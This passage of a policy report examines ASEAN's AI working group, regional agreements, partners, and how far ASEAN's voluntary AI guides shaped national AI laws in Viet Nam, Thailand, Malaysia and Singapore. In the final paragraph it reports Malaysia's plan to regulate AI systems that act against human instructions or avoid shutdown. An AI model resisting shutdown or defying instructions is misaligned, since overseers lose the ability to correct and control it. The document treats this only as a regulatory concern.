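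ASEAN (2026) reported that leaders at the May summit "looked forward to the adoption" of the declaration, and in July Kao said the target was the November summit. It is unclear whether they adopted it there. ASEAN's plans for the declaration included an action plan, so it may lead to more work on AI standards for firms, which WG-AI's remit also covers.

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement is legally the most important of the three because it binds its parties. It came from ASEAN's economic negotiations, which the digital ministers had only pledged in Hanoi to support. Ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, and the Philippine president handed it to Kao the next day, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026).

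The agreement was not yet in force in early December. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reported that it would take effect 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027. Xinhua gave the date as "early 2027", citing the ASEAN Secretariat.

The agreement's AI provisions cover cooperation between regulators. They do not turn the 2024 or 2025 guide into law, but they could give regulators a treaty basis for discussing the questions WG-AI discusses.

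### Japan, the United States and China

Japan's cooperation with the group is the most specific. Besides the testing work, the January statement covers cooperation on "related legal and regulatory frameworks" among ASEAN members, with reference to international discussions and risk-based approaches. Japan and ASEAN also agreed to explore links with the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which would bring more ASEAN governments into discussions of the G7 code. Japan has an interest in this because it led the process that produced the code.

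The United States has focused more on investment and supply chains. At the ministers' roundtable in Singapore on 20 May 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented Pax Silica, an American effort to build a network of trusted partners around technology supply chains. CAND reported that Helberg also discussed joint investment in Southeast Asia.

China's cooperation with ASEAN includes an AI industry innovation centre, a digital academy and an action plan for 2026–2030, all of which the digital ministers noted or endorsed in January. In Shanghai in July, Kao called for closer coordination with China on standards, training, cross-border data and safety norms.

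AI came up again at the ASEAN–China summit on 16 November. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued for practical digital and AI cooperation, according to CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China* (2026). Malaysia's request was closer to WG-AI's subject. It wanted ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

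China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and invited Singapore to take part. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (September 2026) reported that ASEAN had no position on WAICO or Pax Silica, and that Singapore would consider the invitation in light of its wider relations with China and others.

This limits what "collective voice", another aim in the Hanoi declaration, can mean for the working group. Its officials can compare technical standards with Japan or discuss training with American companies, but joining a coalition led by Washington or Beijing is a foreign-policy choice for each government.

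### Plans for 2027

On 17 November 2026, Wong accepted the ASEAN chairmanship for 2027. Its theme is "deeper integration, wider partnerships", and Wong spoke of moving towards a single market where companies can operate more easily across borders, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

Singapore's AI plans fit that commercial emphasis. They include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders for companies in the region (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, also wants to build on the Philippines' work to bring AI to small firms. WG-AI could contribute common tests that make businesses more willing to use AI systems from another member state.

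The next decisions on the group's work are likely to come in January, when the digital ministers meet in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei. By then, Kao's deadline for formally establishing ASEAN AI SAFE will have passed. If the network has still not opened, the ministers could use the meeting to settle its funding and its relationship with WG-AI.

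## Do the group's voluntary guides shape national AI laws?

The evidence so far suggests that the guides have shaped national AI laws only a little. Brunei drew on ASEAN's guidance when it prepared its own voluntary guidelines. Viet Nam's AI law and the Thai and Malaysian proposals share general principles with the guides, but governments could have found those principles in several older documents, and the rules built on them differ from country to country.

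### What would count as influence?

If the guides shape national AI rules, those rules should use the guides' principles, definitions or tools, or at least be more compatible across member states than they would have been without the guides. The second effect is hard to check because nobody can observe what rules member states would have written if ASEAN had not published the guides.

Similarity to ASEAN's guide is weak evidence on its own that the guide shaped a national AI policy. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a University of Cambridge policy brief (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the OECD published its AI principles in 2019 and that every ASEAN member adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. ASEAN then consulted UNESCO's principles for its 2024 guide. When a Malaysian consultation paper calls for transparency and accountability, the idea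 could therefore have come from ASEAN, UNESCO, the OECD or the EU. Better evidence would be a government naming the guide as a source or copying a feature found only in it.

### Four national approaches

| | Legal status in early December 2026 | Approach to risk | Known reference to the ASEAN guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | Law in force since 1 March 2026 | Stricter duties for systems that could do more harm | None |
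| Thailand | Draft; consultation closed in August | Some uses banned; high-risk systems named by royal decree | None |
| Malaysia | Bill due in Parliament in early 2027 | Three tiers, based on intent and risk of harm | None |
| Singapore | No general AI law | Voluntary frameworks, existing laws and sector regulators | Its main framework is older than the guides |

Viet Nam's AI law is the first comprehensive one in the region. According to *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026), providers of riskier systems face heavier duties, such as documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must also keep a contact point in the country. Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Those periods end in March and September 2027, so it is too early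 to judge how the law works in practice.

Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) published its draft AI law in July 2026 and took comments until 14 August, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Cabinet does not appear to have approved it since. *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, predicted that the law would take six to 24 months to come into force.

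The Thai draft would ban subliminal manipulation and broad, unfair discrimination based on irrelevant data. The government would designate high-risk systems in areas such as health, energy and transport. Those responsible for damage would have to pay for it even if they were not negligent, and fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

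Malaysia's National AI Office consulted on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) expected the government to table it that year, but in October the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said it would be early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The Bill would set up a central AI authority and three risk tiers. Tier 1 systems, which would be illegal, are those developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. Tier 2 systems create a risk of harm without that intent, and Tier 3 systems have no foreseeable material harm.

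Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, and the public could complain directly to the authority. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November that the reports would help the government find patterns of risk and improve safeguards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Malaysia is also developing an AI safety institute to test systems and work out evaluation methods and safety standards.

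Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks combined with existing laws and regulators. Kashyap gives the example of banking. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses banks, reviewed how some of them managed AI and published good practices. It cannot fine a bank for departing from these practices, but its inspectors can take them into account, and a bank that does badly may face closer scrutiny. Voluntary guidance has some force when it comes from a licensing authority, but ASEAN has no such authority behind its guides.

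### Where did the national rules come from?

Brunei is the best-documented case of borrowing from ASEAN. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report by the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, says that Brunei's planned AI guidelines drew on ASEAN and British documents. Roupakia and colleagues describe a three-level model of human involvement in Brunei's policy, which resembles the one in ASEAN's 2024 guide.

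Singapore's 2020 framework already used that model, with three levels of human involvement chosen by the probability and severity of harm. The 2024 guide therefore resembles Singapore's framework because Singapore influenced ASEAN, and Brunei may have taken the model from either.

Thailand's ETDA said in May 2025 that it had modelled its earlier draft AI rules on the EU's legal framework and now needed to rethink them, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). Those drafts were about two years old, so Thailand had chosen the EU model before ASEAN launched its guide in 2024. Chua and colleagues found that Viet Nam had also borrowed the EU's risk-based approach in an earlier draft law on the digital technology industry.

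Malaysia's proposal is harder to trace to ASEAN's guides. It separates "developers" from "deployers", as the 2024 guide does, whereas the EU's AI Act calls developers "providers". It also weighs likelihood, severity and reversibility, which all appear in ASEAN's method but are ordinary terms in risk management. Malaysia has five principles to ASEAN's seven, and its list has no separate heading for fairness or robustness.

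Malaysia and ASEAN differ on incident reporting. Malaysia would include weaknesses and near misses (Baker McKenzie, 2026), whereas ASEAN's term covers only failures that cause sufficiently severe harm. For example, if a hospital's AI system recommended a dangerous dose and a nurse noticed in time, Malaysia could treat that as a reportable incident, but it would not be an incident under ASEAN's usage. However, Malaysia had no finished regional definition to adopt.

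The law firms' summaries of the Thai and Malaysian proposals do not mention the ASEAN guides. This omission is only weak evidence that the drafters ignored the guides, because lawyers write such summaries to warn clients about new duties and have little reason to discuss where the wording came from.

UNESCO's influence is easier to document, partly because it offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology to help them find gaps in their laws and institutions. ASEAN's risk template, by contrast, is for companies. According to Roupakia and colleagues, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had completed the UNESCO assessment by mid-2025. Chua and colleagues report that Indonesia and the Philippines used it to develop policy.

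### Liu's "normative floor"

Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, gives the guides a larger role. In a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026), Liu argues that the guides form a voluntary "normative floor", close to OECD and UNESCO norms, and that governments build different structures on it. Liu compares the same four states and finds that they agree on principles but differ sharply on scope, risk classification, institutions, liability and regulatory sandboxes. None reproduces the EU's system. Liu calls Singapore's approach the "adjacent-law model" because it governs AI through laws written for other purposes.

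The mortgage example used earlier for the 2024 guide shows how far the rules diverge. Suppose a bank runs the same AI model for assessing mortgage applicants in all four countries:

- In Viet Nam, if the model was in use before March 2026, the bank has until September 2027 to comply with the AI law.
- In Thailand, finance is not among the areas listed for high-risk designation, so the bank might avoid those duties. If the model discriminated unfairly on a large scale, however, the ban could apply.
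- In Malaysia, the proposed baseline harms are death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of liberty and breach of a written law. A biased refusal would probably count only if it broke some other law.
- In Singapore, the financial regulator would expect the bank to test the model before and after launch and to keep records for inspection.

Liu is therefore right about divergence. "Floor" is less convincing, because it suggests a minimum that every state meets, and members can ignore the guides. In mid-2025, Chua and colleagues found that Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no national AI strategy and had taken only limited steps towards regulation. The guides are closer to a shared vocabulary. Much of that vocabulary came from elsewhere, so agreement on principles cannot show how much ASEAN added.

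Liu also concludes that the "ASEAN Way", the bloc's habit of consensus and non-interference, is working largely as designed. That is fair if the aim was to let each government choose, but then almost any amount of divergence would count as success. A stricter measure is whether a company can reuse its work across borders. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that rules can be compatible without following one model, because their effect matters more than their form. Malaysia and Viet Nam could, for instance, accept the same safety test while keeping different risk tiers. WG-AI's planned benchmarks could make that possible, but the four states do not appear to have agreed to recognise one another's tests.

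Even common tests might not be enough for states to agree on which AI models to trust. Liu warns that governments may come to judge AI by where it comes from as well as how it behaves. If one state trusts a model because it passed a test and its neighbour rejects it because of the supplier's nationality, a regional benchmark will not settle the disagreement.

### Should the guidance stay voluntary?

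Much of the case for voluntary guidance is that ASEAN's members are so unequal. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 index of responsible AI that ranked Singapore 11th in the world and put Laos and Myanmar in the bottom 15 percent. Myanmar is in a civil war, and Timor-Leste is still building basic services. A binding duty to audit AI systems would have little effect in a country with nobody to carry out or check the audits.

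Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same inequality, arguing that ASEAN should explore a binding agreement because weaker states have not put the guides into practice. But a treaty would not by itself supply the missing money and staff. NBR, an American research institute, suggested in September 2025 that ASEAN assess which countries are ready for enforceable rules, with Singapore as a possible benchmark. That would spare the least prepared countries from rules they cannot yet carry out, although Singapore is an odd model for binding AI rules because it has chosen not to pass a general AI law. Liu does not consider such a law a reliable measure of a state's ability to govern AI.

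Voluntary guides also preserve national sovereignty and are quicker to agree on than binding rules. Roupakia and colleagues note that the light-touch approach made unanimous adoption possible. WG-AI finished its generative AI guide within ten months of its founding, while the binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement, already under negotiation then, will not take effect until 2027. However, the same researchers found that national policies were largely voluntary, with few enforceable safeguards, and in March 2025 they found that no ASEAN country had banned mass surveillance or social scoring by AI. They want governments to turn the guides into national law, with enforceable safeguards for high-risk systems, especially in public services.

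This would keep the regional text voluntary and leave enforcement to ASEAN's members, which already have the power to enforce rules. It is probably the most realistic form of binding regulation for the region. Its weakness is that eleven governments could each turn the same guide into a different law.

Supporters of voluntary rules also argue that these rules leave companies room to experiment. Kashyap accepts that firms may need time to comply with new AI laws, but points out that consumer protection, data protection and licensing rules still apply in the meantime. Banks and hospitals can already demand test results from suppliers and run their own tests in local languages, and a delay is easier to defend if they do.

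The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees the voluntary approach as a possible stopgap that risks fragmentation as members follow different outside models. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that outsiders could exploit a patchwork of rules by operating where oversight is weakest. Both concerns are reasonable, but the differences in the mortgage example come mostly from national laws and drafts. The guides did not create those differences, but they were too general, and in Thailand's case too late, to prevent them.

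In June 2026 Indonesia's communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, urged ASEAN countries to develop a common framework for governing AI, according to Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). She warned that unequal access to AI could widen the gaps within and between countries. Her call came more than two years after the 2024 guide, which suggests that Indonesia, ASEAN's most populous member, does not think the existing guidance is enough. She did not clearly call for binding law, however. She also said that governments should not slow AI development, and Indonesia's own presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics were still awaiting signature in September.

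Critics also suspect that industry has shaped the guidance. Access Partnership's *AI Governance in Southeast Asia* called the draft of the 2024 guide resolutely business-friendly and said that technology companies had reportedly contributed to it. Companies also lobby over binding laws. Two days before Viet Nam's law took effect, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium, but the law started on schedule. The public could see that request and compare it with the result, which is harder when officials draft a guide in private.

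Malaysia plans to go further than the guides on advanced AI, which they barely cover. In October 2026 Gobind said that Malaysia's Bill would address AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. The July proposal does not fit that aim well, because its ban depends on human intent. A system that resisted shutdown without anyone intending harm would probably fall into Tier 2, which would allow it subject to risk assessment, monitoring and human oversight.
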